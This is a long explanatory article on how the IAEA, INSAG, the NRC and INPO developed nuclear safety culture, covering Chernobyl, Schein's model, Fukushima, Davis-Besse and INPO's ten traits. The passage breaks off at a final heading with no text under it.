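# How the IAEA and the nuclear industry developed safety culture after INSAG-4

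## INSAG-4's definition and the practical advice of INSAG-15

Safety culture means the characteristics and attitudes of organizations and individuals that give safety issues overriding priority and the attention their significance warrants. The term came out of the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Over the next thirty years, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the nuclear industry developed it from a phrase in an accident report into practical advice, lists of traits and formal requirements on management.

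The IAEA is an intergovernmental organization in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and issues safety standards for it. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) advises the IAEA's Director General. Under the IAEA's *Terms of Reference* (2022) for the group, the Director General appoints up to 18 experts, who serve four-year terms in a personal capacity, not as delegates of their governments or employers. INSAG's numbered reports are advice and are not part of the IAEA's safety standards.

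On 26 April 1986, operators at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant began an electrical test at low power, and a power surge destroyed the reactor. Soviet experts explained the accident at a meeting in Vienna that August and said the operators had broken a long series of rules. In the week after the meeting, INSAG wrote the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1. INSAG concluded that, in addition to having properly reviewed procedures, plants had to create and maintain a "nuclear safety culture", a process of reinforcement alongside discipline.

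INSAG later changed its mind about the operators. In the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, it reported that some of the supposed violations had broken no rule. For instance, the 1986 meeting had been told that continuous operation below 700 megawatts of thermal power was banned, but no such ban had existed. INSAG still thought the operators' critical actions were badly judged. However, it now applied the term "safety culture", first used to correct the conduct of plant staff, to the whole Soviet nuclear industry, and found deficiencies throughout the bodies that designed, ran and regulated its plants.

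### The definition and its three levels

In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), or INSAG-4, INSAG defined safety culture as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear plant safety issues get, "as an overriding priority", the attention their significance warrants. INSAG chose the words to cover structures as well as attitudes, and organizations as well as the people in them. "Overriding" means that safety comes first when it conflicts with the production schedule. Under the last part of the definition, a serious issue should get more attention than a trivial one.

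INSAG-4 describes three levels of commitment to safety. At the policy level, corporate leaders publish a safety policy, make clear who is accountable, provide staff and money, and arrange regular reviews by competent people outside the normal chain of command. Managers shape the working environment by defining responsibilities, controlling working practices, training people, auditing the results, and rewarding and disciplining staff. INSAG warned them against tying incentives to output alone. Individuals respond with a questioning attitude, a rigorous and prudent approach, and good communication. Before starting a job, a worker with a questioning attitude asks what could go wrong and what to do if it does.

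This left open how to tell whether an organization had such a culture. INSAG expected every organization to respond to the description with "But this is what we do already". Because the definition identifies the culture by its effect, managers who believe that safety issues already get due attention will also believe that they have a safety culture. INSAG's answer was that intangible attitudes produce tangible signs that people can examine. INSAG-4 therefore ends with lists of questions, meant as an aid to self-examination and not as a yes/no checklist. One question in the main text is whether staff follow procedures strictly even when quicker methods are available. However, such a sign does not reliably reveal an attitude, since a worker may follow a procedure out of conviction or because a supervisor is watching. Later IAEA guidance used the organizational psychologist Edgar Schein's model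 of culture to address this problem.

The definition also gave little help to managers who wanted to strengthen safety culture. The foreword to the IAEA's *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (Safety Reports Series No. 11, 1998) acknowledges that INSAG-4's definition was widely known but that nobody had adequately summarized its practical applications.

### Three stages of development

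In 2002 INSAG took up the practical question in *Key Practical Issues in Strengthening Safety Culture* (INSAG-15), a short IAEA report for executives, managers and first-line supervisors. Its framework came from the 1998 report, which described three stages in how organizations come to understand safety. The table combines the two accounts.

| | Stage 1: compliance with rules | Stage 2: safety as an organizational goal | Stage 3: continuous improvement |
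|---|---|---|---|
| View of safety | A technical matter and an outside demand | A management goal with targets, even without pressure from a regulator | A process that everyone can improve |
| Who does the work | Managers by edict, through safety professionals | Still largely safety professionals, with little consultation of workers | A large share of employees, often in teams |
| Response to a mistake | Blame the person for breaking the rule | Add procedures and retrain, with a little less blame | Find out what happened and change the work process |
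| Safety and production | Short-term profit is all-important | Safety seems to cost money and output | Each depends on the other |

INSAG called this a simple and idealized picture. The stages overlap, and one department may be well ahead of another. To help an organization work out which stage it has reached, INSAG-15 offers three questions: how far safety is based on high engineering standards, whether there are clear goals and a comprehensive system for managing safety, and whether most people at all levels routinely take part in improving it. INSAG thought, without giving figures, that most nuclear organizations could answer well on engineering and management systems but fewer could on participation.

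An organization that tries to reach the third stage must keep up the first two, because everything else depends on good engineering and the habit of following rules. At Chernobyl, for example, a more committed workforce could not have fully made up for the plant's defects. According to INSAG-7, the plant fell well short of the Soviet safety standards in force when it was designed, and its control room made unsafe reactor conditions hard to detect.

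### Commitment, procedures and the habit of stopping

Most of INSAG-15 covers six issues that INSAG thought the third stage depends on: commitment, the use of procedures, conservative decision making, reporting, challenging unsafe acts, and learning. For each issue, it describes what goes wrong and gives a set of questions.

Commitment comes first because employees are good at spotting a gap between "fine words and reality". If a director praises safety and then presses for an early restart, staff learn that the restart matters more. INSAG-15 therefore asks leaders for things that staff can see: money, time at the plant spent looking at safety, and enough knowledge of nuclear safety to judge the issues. One of its questions for chief executives is whether, after an unexpected outage, they asked first about the safety implications or about when the plant would be back online.

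Workers follow a procedure conscientiously when they understand the risk behind it, but find a way around one that seems pointless or unworkable. At first this may be a minor rule with little bearing on safety. If supervisors let this pass, going around rules becomes normal, and in time even vital safety procedures lose their special standing. INSAG's remedy was to keep procedures few and simple, explain the reasons for them and write them with the people who will use them. This advice is hard to reconcile with the typical second-stage response to a mistake, which is to add another procedure. INSAG's test question is whether a system of work-arounds has begun to develop, with or without managers' tacit approval.

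Conservative decision making means assuming that the worst could happen and holding back when in doubt. It needs deliberate effort because good protection creates a false sense of security. Nuclear plants rely on defence in depth, several layers of protection arranged so that one failure does not lead to disaster. People who work behind those layers can easily come to think that others have taken care of safety, and that accidents at other plants could not happen at theirs. INSAG-15 recommends pausing before each task, for example by using the STAR routine (stop, think, act, review), and praising anyone who stops work because of a reasonable doubt. One test of a plant's commitment to this practice is whether senior managers visibly support that person when the stoppage reduces production.

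The operators in the Chernobyl test did the opposite. When they could not bring the reactor back to the planned 700 megawatts, they went ahead at 200. INSAG-7 says they "did not stop and think" and changed the test conditions on the spot.

INSAG-15 advises challenging unsafe acts because nearly all events begin with a small unsafe act or a poor plant condition. Such a flaw can have no effect for years, until a second failure combines with it. A supervisor who ignores the flaw leaves it in place and teaches everyone nearby that it is acceptable, or in INSAG-15's words, "to tolerate is to validate". Chernobyl had such a flaw, because lowering its control rods from their highest position could at first increase the reaction in the lower part of the core. Staff at Ignalina, another Soviet-built plant, had noticed this effect in 1983, but INSAG-7 records that no correction followed.

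Workers need knowledge to recognize a flaw and confidence to speak up about it, and that confidence depends partly on the society around the plant. The 1998 IAEA report describes a national culture that readily accepts large differences in status. Strict obedience in such a culture may help safety on an ordinary day but become dangerous when a hazard changes during a job and someone should stop and question the instruction. INSAG-15 asks whether staff find it acceptable to challenge unsafe practices.

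### Reporting, blame and the regulator

Near misses are events that could have done harm but did not. They are much more common and more varied than harmful events, so a plant can learn from them before anyone gets hurt. INSAG also wanted the lessons shared with other work groups and other plants. According to INSAG-7, the staff at Chernobyl did not know the nature and causes of a 1975 accident at the Leningrad plant, which had the same type of reactor.

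INSAG-15 gives a rule of thumb that near misses usually outnumber actual events by at least ten to one. Managers can compare their own plant's ratio with it to judge whether people report what they see. For example, a hypothetical plant that records 10 events and 20 near misses in a year probably had at least 100 near misses, so at least 80 went unreported. If the managers then win the staff's trust, the next year might bring 10 events and 150 reported near misses. The total number of reports would rise from 30 to 160, but the plant would be no more dangerous than before, and its managers would know far more about it.

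A regulator who looks only at the total number of reports will think the plant is in trouble. If inspections and penalties follow, staff learn that candour is punished, reports fall back to 30, and the plant appears to have recovered. INSAG warned regulators against overreacting in this way, because it could stifle changes that would improve safety in the long run. It also held that "safety culture cannot be directly regulated". A regulator can require a plant to have a reporting system, but staff's willingness to use it depends on trust between colleagues and managers. Regulators can, however, watch their own influence, and INSAG recommended that they draw up a parallel set of questions for themselves, including how they affect the operator's culture for good or ill.

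The ten-to-one rule is of limited use because INSAG attributed it to research without citing a study, and the ratio depends on what a plant counts as a near miss. Hiding events can also improve the ratio. If the staff of the invented plant had hidden five of the ten events in the first year, the ratio would have doubled from two to four. A high ratio therefore proves little by itself, although a low one is a good reason to suspect underreporting.

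People will report problems only if they believe that neither they nor their colleagues will suffer for it. INSAG did not rule out discipline, however. It called for a "just" culture, in which managers and workforce agree beforehand which acts deserve blame. People are not blamed for honest errors or near misses, but they can be blamed for malicious acts and for deliberately breaking a procedure known to be "workable, intelligible and correct". Managers must therefore check the procedure before they punish someone for breaking it. A good reporting culture does not accept failure to report an issue that may harm safety.

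The main text of INSAG-15 treats conscientious workers who keep making mistakes despite coaching and retraining as a difficult issue and leaves it unresolved. However, one of the report's questions lists significant and repeated shortcomings in competence among the culpable cases. INSAG-4 had already described a delicate balance in which managers must discipline gross negligence and repeated deficiency, but never in a way that encourages people to conceal errors.

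### Learning and decline

INSAG's sixth issue is the learning organization. INSAG claims that a plant which stops looking for improvements slips backwards. Employees should compare their work with the best practice elsewhere, carry out their own improvements where that is safe, and make sure the reasons for each change are not forgotten. Schemes that reward suggestions tend to lose momentum, and INSAG-15 recommends standing teams that keep improving their own work areas. It also asks senior managers how they know that they are not becoming complacent.

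Three conditions underlie this and the other five issues. Managers have to check that staff have received and understood a safety message, since sending it doesn't ensure either. They also have to set priorities, because a long list of improvements that are never made causes cynicism. Everyone must know who is accountable for what, especially during a reorganization.

INSAG reprinted a five-stage pattern from INSAG-13, its 1999 report on the management of operational safety, to show how plants decline when they fail to keep learning. The first stage is overconfidence, which grows out of good results and praise from outside evaluators. In the second, complacency, minor events start to occur, nobody properly studies what they mean together, and managers delay or cancel improvement programmes. In the third, denial, the events become more frequent and some are significant, but people still regard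 them as isolated and reject critical audit findings as invalid. In the fourth, danger, a few potentially severe events have occurred, managers dismiss even the regulator's criticism as biased, and internal oversight staff are often afraid to confront them. In the fifth, collapse, the problems are plain to everyone, and the plant usually needs new management and a very expensive recovery programme.

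INSAG wanted managers to recognize decline in the first two stages, or early in the third at the latest. Decline is hardest to see then, because good results encourage overconfidence and the self-assessments that might reveal trouble are among the first things to weaken. INSAG-15 cautions that indicators of safety culture are difficult to measure reliably and should not be given too much weight, though they can show progress and point to areas that need attention. The IAEA's *Trending of Low Level Events and Near Misses to Enhance Safety Performance* (2005) warns that the industry-wide drop in significant events could hide many minor events and near misses that plants had failed to capture. In addition to self-assessment, INSAG recommended that people independent of line management appraise the plant and be asked specifically whether its standards were falling.

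## Schein's three levels of culture in IAEA guidance

The IAEA used the work of Edgar Schein at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to interpret the tangible signs that INSAG-4 relied on. Schein defined culture as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group develops as it learns to cope with the problems of surviving in its environment and staying together. When a solution keeps working, members teach it to newcomers as the right way to think and act, and eventually stop noticing that it is an assumption.

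*Safety culture in nuclear installations* (2002), an IAEA training guide also known as TECDOC-1329, starts from this definition. The foreword divides the IAEA's thinking about safety culture into four phases. The IAEA first defined safety culture, then studied how to assess it, and then how to enhance it. In the fourth phase it wanted to understand culture itself, which it hoped would lead to better assessments and earlier warnings of decline.

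INSAG-15 describes culture as "the way we do things around here". Three months later, in TECDOC-1329, the IAEA warned that this phrase oversimplifies, because what people do is only a product of their culture. Managers can change behaviour by enforcing new practices, but staff whose assumptions have not changed may drop those practices when a supervisor stops insisting on them. The summary of the IAEA's *Human and Organizational Aspects of Assuring Nuclear Safety* (2019), the proceedings of a 2016 conference, still describes safety culture as "the way we do safety around here" and credits the phrase to Schein.

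### The three levels

Artefacts are what a newcomer can see and hear, including buildings, documents, stories, rituals and behaviour. They are hard to interpret. A safety awards ceremony, for example, may reflect real concern about safety or only a wish to look good.

Espoused values are those people say they support, such as teamwork or "safety is the top priority". An outsider can find them by asking questions or reading a strategic plan. They often conflict with the artefacts, as when a company praises teamwork but rewards employees for outperforming each other.

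Basic assumptions are beliefs so taken for granted that members of an organization seldom notice or discuss them. Managers may never say whether they think workers are lazy or self-directed, but the belief affects how closely they supervise and how much they delegate. Such assumptions are hard to change because questioning them makes people anxious. According to the IAEA, people would rather reinterpret events to fit an assumption than question it, even if this distorts what happened.

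The IAEA also distinguished culture from climate, the atmosphere in an organization at a particular time as its members experience it. People are more aware of climate than of culture, and climate changes faster. For instance, after a friendly new manager arrives, staff may say that they feel freer to raise problems, which is a change in climate. But they may still take it for granted that anyone who admits a mistake will eventually be punished for it, an assumption that is part of the culture.

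### Finding the assumptions

TECDOC-1329 describes a self-assessment by a group of people from the main parts of the organization, preferably with an outside facilitator. The group first lists artefacts. Members recall what struck them when they joined the organization, and answer prompts about how people make decisions, how they handle disagreement and how often they see senior managers. Next, the group lists espoused values, many of which can be taken from formal documents, and compares the two lists. Where behaviour and stated values conflict, a deeper assumption probably explains the conflict, and the group tries to identify it. Finally, the group considers which assumptions help the organization reach its safety goals and which hinder it.

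Schein described an example in a keynote address at the 2016 IAEA conference. A power company gave its employees timeout cards, which let anyone stop a job that seemed unsafe until a safety inspector cleared it. Injuries and accidents fell. The company then asked supervisors to report every timeout so it could see where its old equipment most needed maintenance. Area managers, whose bosses judged them largely on productivity, noticed that some groups stopped work more often than others and asked the supervisors why. The supervisors told their crews to call fewer timeouts. The crews did so and took more risks, and senior managers did not find out.

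A group that followed the IAEA's procedure would list the cards, the falling number of timeouts and the measures of productivity as artefacts. The main espoused value would be the chief executive's statement that safety had to be the number one priority. The artefacts conflict with that value, because supervisors had to explain themselves when their crews put safety first. Employees told Schein in focus groups that top managers did not really care about safety. Schein thought that executives in such companies instead assume that once they announce a priority, everyone below will carry it out and report any difficulty. If that is the assumption, another announcement will not help. Schein's remedy was for executives to hold their immediate subordinates accountable for bringing them bad news.

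A questionnaire might have missed all this, because employees asked whether safety is a priority can truthfully answer that the company says it is. The IAEA thought no commercial questionnaire could satisfactorily assess an organization's safety culture, but it encouraged plants to design their own as part of a wider assessment. In *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture*, a paper for an IAEA meeting, Schein (2014) objected that most surveys cover only selected elements of a culture, usually how employees feel about their organization. Schein preferred to interview groups because a culture belongs to a group.

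In one method that Schein recommended, a consultant asks workers what the important rules are, whether it is ever acceptable to break them, and why it is acceptable in a particular case. The last question brings out the underlying assumption. In one New York case, workers in manholes took off their safety glasses on a hot day because the lenses steamed up and they could not see. A compliance survey would have recorded the violation but not the reason.

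### Changing the assumptions

The model of change in TECDOC-1329 draws on the social psychologist Kurt Lewin. It begins with disconfirmation, when an accident, a scandal or a financial threat shows people that their old ways no longer work. If they take this seriously, they feel survival anxiety, a fear of what will happen unless they change. They also feel learning anxiety, because while they learn a new way of working they may be incompetent for a while, be punished for it, and lose their identity or their place in the group.

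People change only when survival anxiety is greater than learning anxiety. The IAEA advised managers to reduce learning anxiety by creating psychological safety, rather than to frighten staff more. Employees need training, chances to practise and make mistakes, role models, support from others in the same position, and a reward system that fits the new behaviour. Managers at the power company increased learning anxiety when they questioned the crews that used their timeout cards.

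Once people feel safe enough, they can redefine a basic concept. Engineers who think of safety as purely technical, for instance, may come to see that it also depends on people and organizations. The new concept lasts if it fits their other beliefs and their colleagues' expectations. The IAEA advised managers to start by specifying the new way of working and then change only the parts of the culture that hinder it.

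### The assumption behind Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power supply at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and operators could not keep three of its reactors cool. The IAEA's Director General, Yukiya Amano, wrote that people in Japan widely assumed such an accident was "simply unthinkable" (quoted in World Nuclear News, *Complacency contributed to Fukushima accident, says Amano*).

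The second technical volume of the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) gives the evidence for this. Haage and Heppell-Masys (2016), in *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, report that 11 international experts carried out the analysis. The experts sorted about 4,900 facts into categories and looked for common themes. They concluded that the plant's owner (the Tokyo Electric Power Company, or TEPCO), the regulator and the public had shared and reinforced the basic assumption that robust design and existing measures would protect nuclear plants against any risk that planners had postulated.

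The assumption affected how people handled contrary information. In 2008 TEPCO obtained an estimate that a tsunami at the site could exceed 15 metres. It asked a society of civil engineers to check the estimate, but the tsunami came before the review was finished. TEPCO had raised the tsunami height that the plant had to withstand to only 6.1 metres. After an earthquake damaged another TEPCO plant in 2007, the local government proposed a drill that combined an earthquake with a nuclear emergency. The regulator replied that this combination was extremely unlikely, and other officials worried that the drill would give the public the wrong idea. The local government replaced the earthquake in the drill with heavy snowfall.

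TEPCO also had the right espoused values. In November 2009 it adopted seven principles of safety culture, under which staff were to be strongly aware of the risks of nuclear power and always keep a questioning attitude. The company promoted the principles through case studies and visits, and evaluated its sites against them. After the accident it admitted that these efforts had been a campaign that did not go deep enough. The IAEA likewise judged that the efforts had not challenged basic assumptions.

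However, some of the evidence suggests a conscious calculation. TEPCO later acknowledged fearing that if it announced the risk of a larger tsunami, people would demand perfect protection and the plant would have to shut down until it was in place. This fear implies that TEPCO had noticed the risk. The IAEA answered that people knew about the separate dangers but could not imagine them all happening together, and that their confidence led them to reject inconvenient information both consciously and unconsciously. Commercial interest and a shared assumption could well have supported each other, and the analysis does not show how much each contributed.

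The IAEA also warned about hindsight. TEPCO had re-evaluated the tsunami risk at least five times and had raised its seawater pumps, and most countries had not considered accidents at several reactors at once. More than eight years before the accident, the IAEA's TECDOC-1329 had listed a similar belief, that a "properly designed plant is inherently safe", as an example of a basic assumption, but this did not ensure that anyone would identify the belief in Japan in time.

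### A test in two German plants

Assumptions are harder to find before an accident has drawn attention to them. In *Digging deeper!* (2017), Schöbel, Klostermann and colleagues tried to do so at two German nuclear plants with a method based on Schein's levels. At the first plant, 24 middle managers rated how far staff followed 64 work practices, and the researchers kept the 54 that seemed relevant there. They then asked all staff how far the plant followed each practice and how far it ideally should, and about 38% answered. The researchers found gaps in eight practices, counting a gap where at least 40% of respondents rated the ideal two or more points above reality on a seven-point scale.

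To explain the gaps, the researchers held 15 interviews and two one-day workshops, in which employees drew diagrams of what made each problem better or worse. The participants identified 21 assumptions and judged six of them dominant. One gap concerned the practice of not blaming employees who report errors, which 41% of respondents thought fell short. The plant's reporting system guaranteed anonymity and protection from punishment, but at a daily morning meeting, managers blamed individuals and departments for errors that nobody had reported. The participants traced the problem to assumptions such as "Word gets around who made the error". Earlier efforts had tried only to improve how staff saw the reporting system. The participants proposed that the morning meeting also discuss lessons from it.

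Schöbel and colleagues found three gaps at the second plant that had also appeared at the first, but the causes were different. Both plants, for example, were poor at planning for the loss of skilled staff. At one, new employees received extra tasks instead of learning their predecessors' jobs, because people assumed "We help each other". At the other, people assumed that expert knowledge was hard to pass on and had to be bought, but the plant had trouble hiring outside experts. A questionnaire alone would have shown the same problem at both plants and might have led to the same remedy.

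This is good evidence that two plants with similar survey results can need different solutions, but weaker evidence that the researchers found the real assumptions. They judged the method's validity mainly by asking participants to rate it, and the interview and workshop participants were motivated volunteers. At the second plant, where gaps were less common, the researchers also lowered their threshold from 40% to 35%. They could not compare subgroups because the works council was concerned about anonymity, and assumptions that only the shift workers held dropped out when people from all departments voted.

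### Describing a culture or prescribing one

According to TECDOC-1329, no culture is right or wrong except in relation to what the group is trying to do and what its environment allows. Yet the same guide lists 35 characteristics of safety culture, from visible leadership to good housekeeping, and treats them as desirable. The two positions are partly compatible, because every nuclear plant needs to prevent accidents, so an assumption that makes accidents more likely is a bad one for any plant. This justifies judging a culture by its effects, but it does not show that the same 35 characteristics will produce safety everywhere.

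Schein rejected the idea of a universal list and wrote that "there is no ideal safety culture". Safety is a goal, and only a group can have a culture. Even within one plant, executives think mostly about finances, engineers try to design out human error, and operators have to cope with surprises, so each group makes its own assumptions about safety. In the 2016 address, Schein added that the IAEA's list of attributes would suit any effective organization, including a hospital or a restaurant chain.

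However, Schein also prescribed trust, openness and accountability in the address, as conditions that every safe organization must meet, whereas the 2014 paper had called "there must be trust in the organization" a relatively useless criterion. The two statements are easier to reconcile if trust is a general aim and each plant has to work out how its own groups can achieve it.

Another weakness of the IAEA's list is that it contains few basic assumptions. By the IAEA's own count, 29 of the 35 characteristics are artefacts or espoused values, the upper levels of Schein's model, and only six are basic assumptions. Some of those six, such as "view of mistakes", are topics on which a group might hold an assumption rather than assumptions themselves. The IAEA expected to add more basic assumptions as analysts became more skilled. It also classifies the idea that safety can always be improved as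 a basic assumption in one place and an espoused value in another. At a plant, the idea could be either, depending on whether people take it for granted or merely say it.

Packer, a management consultant, had already pointed out in *A framework for the organizational assumptions underlying safety culture* (2002) that this level was poorly understood. Packer suggested asking what people unconsciously take the safety problem to be, what they think would solve it, and how they think the organization should go about solving it. In Japan before 2011, for instance, people saw the problem as a limited set of technical risks and the solution as robust design, so they gave less attention to preparing the organization for a severe accident. Assessors can use the framework to decide what to examine, but it does not prescribe the assumptions that people at a good plant should hold.

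### Critics of the cultural approach

Other critics question the focus on culture itself. Schöbel and colleagues summarize several of them. Andrew Hopkins argued that practitioners treat culture as a matter of individual mindsets, and so blame workers' attitudes for accidents that working conditions helped to cause. Carl Rollenhagen thought that talk of culture can hide faults in a plant's technology. He and Teemu Reiman later argued that safety culture is poorly integrated with engineering principles. They also criticized questionnaires, because fixed questions may miss issues that staff neglect or consider unimportant.

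Schöbel and colleagues replied that their diagrams led employees to examine managers' behaviour and the links between parts of the plant. At the first plant, the workshops did shift attention away from employees who were reluctant to report and towards the morning meeting. Schein partly agreed with the critics. The 2014 paper says risks come from the work itself, and that designers, operators and executives should start with the risks that worry them most.

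The IAEA holds that effective improvement has to reach basic assumptions, and TECDOC-1329 warns that coerced changes in behaviour will not last. Schöbel and colleagues were more cautious about changing assumptions, because one assumption can do both good and harm. Employees at both plants believed that "If it is formalized, it works". This belief supports careful work, but it also produces more paperwork, and people under pressure may then ignore rules or withhold information. The researchers therefore tentatively suggested changing the system around an assumption so that the assumption does less harm. Schein expected that safer habits would gradually become part of a working group's culture once the group had developed them for itself.

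The German plants never carried out their planned improvements, so a follow-up there could not test whether such changes work. In June 2011, after Fukushima, the German government decided to close all the country's nuclear plants within 11 years, and staff lost interest in the improvements.

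## INPO's ten traits and the evidence from plant surveys

After a near-accident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the US nuclear industry began to write down what a good safety culture looks like in practice. Meanwhile, the IAEA was studying culture through Schein's model.

In early March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant were repairing a nozzle, one of the tubes that carry control rod equipment through the lid of the reactor vessel. The nozzle tipped over because acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid that should have held it upright. According to the *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator of civilian nuclear power, only a stainless steel lining about 9.5 millimetres thick still held back the high-pressure cooling water. The lining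 was meant to resist corrosion, not to bear that load.

The cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the reactor. Water had leaked through cracks in the nozzle, and the acid corroded the lid. Staff had missed several signs of this. Boric acid had clogged the filters of radiation monitors, coated the fins of air coolers and piled up on the lid, where an inspection found deposits in 2000. The industry and the NRC had considered such corrosion in 1993 and thought it unlikely to become extensive, because they expected plant staff to notice a leak first.

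In 2001 the NRC told plant operators to inspect their nozzles. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, asked to wait until the plant shut down for refuelling in early 2002, and the NRC agreed after the company argued that the risk was limited. FirstEnergy later admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about whether the plant was safe to keep running. The company paid $28 million to settle with the Department of Justice, and the NRC fined it more than $5 million, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*.

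The NRC concluded that weaknesses in safety culture were a root cause. Its task force also criticized the rest of the industry and the NRC itself, which had failed to follow up relevant experience at other plants. The reactor restarted in 2004, and the NRC continued extra inspections through 2009.

### From eight principles to ten traits

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the US nuclear industry's body for raising operating standards. After Davis-Besse, it reviewed its own work. The main finding, which INPO's president reported in a letter to the NRC's chairman (Tollison, 2004), was that INPO had to get better at recognizing problems with safety culture, including excessive pressure to produce, and had to discuss them more openly.

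Tollison enclosed INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004), which lists eight principles, including "Trust permeates the organization" and "Decision-making reflects safety first". Plants had already been trying out a draft for a year. One plant sorted the underlying causes of its recent problems by principle to see where it was weakest.

Meanwhile, the NRC developed its own terms. In 2006 it revised its inspection programme so that inspectors could link the deficiencies they found to aspects of safety culture. INPO wrote about "principles" and "attributes", and the NRC about "components" and "aspects". Plants had to use both sets of terms, and their staff became confused about the essential elements of a safety culture.

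At an NRC workshop in February 2010, representatives of the industry, medical and industrial users of nuclear materials, and the public agreed on a definition of safety culture and eight traits. NRC staff wanted another trait to address complacency, and a survey by INPO showed strong support among plant workers for "questioning attitude". The NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) therefore lists nine traits.

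The NRC's *Safety Culture Common Language* (2014) describes the next round of workshops. In December 2011 the participants added decision-making as a tenth trait, and in April 2012 they wrote 40 attributes that state more specifically what the traits mean. INPO published the results in 2012 as *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture*, also known as INPO 12-012.

INPO took its definition from the NRC's policy statement, which describes nuclear safety culture as the "core values and behaviors" that result from "a collective commitment by leaders and individuals" to put safety ahead of competing goals, in order to protect people and the environment. This newer definition identifies the culture by its source, a shared commitment, rather than by its effect, as INSAG-4 had done.

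Under INSAG-4's definition, the piles of boric acid at Davis-Besse are enough to show that something was wrong, because a serious issue did not get the attention it deserved. Under INPO's, an assessor also has to ask what people valued and how they behaved when safety conflicted with production. INPO's definition is more useful to managers because they can observe behaviour before anything goes wrong.

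The newer definition leaves out organizational structures, which INSAG had deliberately included, and the idea that attention should match an issue's significance, though both appear in the traits. Its verb, "emphasize", is also weaker than INSAG-4's "overriding priority". INPO explained that the definition had to suit every industry that uses nuclear technology, and that safety remains the overriding priority at nuclear power plants.

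### A policy without requirements

Writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, Lochbaum (2014) objected in *NRC and Safety Culture* that the NRC's policy statement requires nothing of plant owners. Lochbaum argued that if a good safety culture is important but optional, a plant with none of the nine traits is as acceptable to the regulator as one with all of them.

Lochbaum also doubted that the NRC had the traits itself. Employees at one of its regional offices told a focus group that they had complained about their supervisors to higher managers in confidence, and that the supervisors had promptly confronted them. Lochbaum argued that a regulator whose staff are afraid to raise concerns cannot regulate effectively.

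The NRC agreed with the legal point, since a policy statement is not binding. It chose a statement because it thought one would engage the organizations it regulates more effectively than a rule would, but it left open the possibility of a rule later. It gave no instructions for carrying out the policy, because it regulates hospitals and industrial radiographers as well as reactors and expected the task to be harder for some than for others.

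Lochbaum was right about the statement, but the NRC can punish violations that a poor culture helps to cause, as it did at Davis-Besse. In 2011 the NRC said it had not developed the traits for use in inspections, but by 2014 it was building parts of the common language into its oversight of reactors. Lacking a trait is still not a violation, but inspectors can use the shared terms to classify the causes of the deficiencies they find.

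This indirect influence depends on inspections. In March 2026 the NRC voted for a leaner oversight programme, citing better performance by the industry. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, this and related changes reduce baseline inspection hours by 38%. Inspectors may therefore have fewer chances to notice deficiencies that point to a safety culture problem.

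### The traits and what they ask of people

INPO arranged the ten traits in three groups, which resemble INSAG-4's three levels of commitment.

| Group | Trait | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Individual commitment to safety | Personal accountability | Everyone takes personal responsibility for safety |
| | Questioning attitude | People avoid complacency and challenge assumptions and anomalies |
| | Safety communication | Communication keeps its focus on safety and flows up as well as down |
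| Management commitment to safety | Leadership accountability | Leaders show their commitment in decisions and behaviour |
| | Decision-making | Decisions that affect safety are systematic, rigorous and thorough |
| | Respectful work environment | Trust and respect exist throughout the organization |
| Management systems | Continuous learning | People look for opportunities to learn and use them |
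| | Problem identification and resolution | People find problems promptly and correct them in proportion to their significance |
| | Environment for raising concerns | Staff can raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation |
| | Work processes | People plan and control work so as to maintain safety |

INPO's introduction uses Schein's idea of culture as learned basic assumptions, but most of the attributes describe observable behaviour. Some, such as "Everyone is treated with dignity and respect", are so general that few managers would disagree with them, but others would change what people do.

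For instance, a plant needs a channel for raising concerns that is independent of line management, so that workers can report a problem with their own supervisor in confidence. Leaders must also align rewards and punishments with safety. The NRC's examples for this attribute include considering whether disciplining one person will discourage others from speaking up. The managers in Schein's example who questioned crews about their timeout cards would not have met this standard.

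The attribute called Conservative Bias puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. Under INPO's 2004 principles, staff were already expected to distinguish prudent choices from merely "allowable" ones. The 2012 version adds that people must determine an action to be "safe in order to proceed, rather than unsafe in order to stop".

Suppose two gauges at a plant measure the same water level, and one reads normal while the other reads low. The operators suspect the second gauge is broken. Under Conservative Bias, they have to establish that the level is adequate, perhaps with a third, independent measurement. If they can't, they put the plant in a safe condition, which may mean shutting down the reactor. If they instead needed proof of danger before stopping, they would keep the reactor running until someone showed that the water was low.

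The NRC's examples support this interpretation. Staff should not automatically blame the instrument for an abnormal reading, and executives should reinforce the expectation that the reactor will be shut down when its condition is uncertain.

The two rules lead to different decisions only while the operators don't know which gauge is right. If the low reading is correct, waiting for proof of danger leaves a reactor running with too little water. If it is wrong, a plant that follows Conservative Bias shuts down because of a broken gauge and loses some electricity production. INPO accepts that this will sometimes happen in order to avoid running a reactor with too little water.

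INPO's rule does not specify how much evidence is enough, and nobody can prove a reactor safe beyond all doubt. The rule also depends on honest evidence. Davis-Besse's operator did present a case that the plant could safely run into 2002, and the NRC accepted it.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) adopted the ten traits in May 2013. Its *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2013) contains the same 40 attributes, slightly reworded. In WANO's version of the Conservative Bias attribute, showing that an action is safe before proceeding is only an example of a prudent choice.

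### The 2010 survey of US plants

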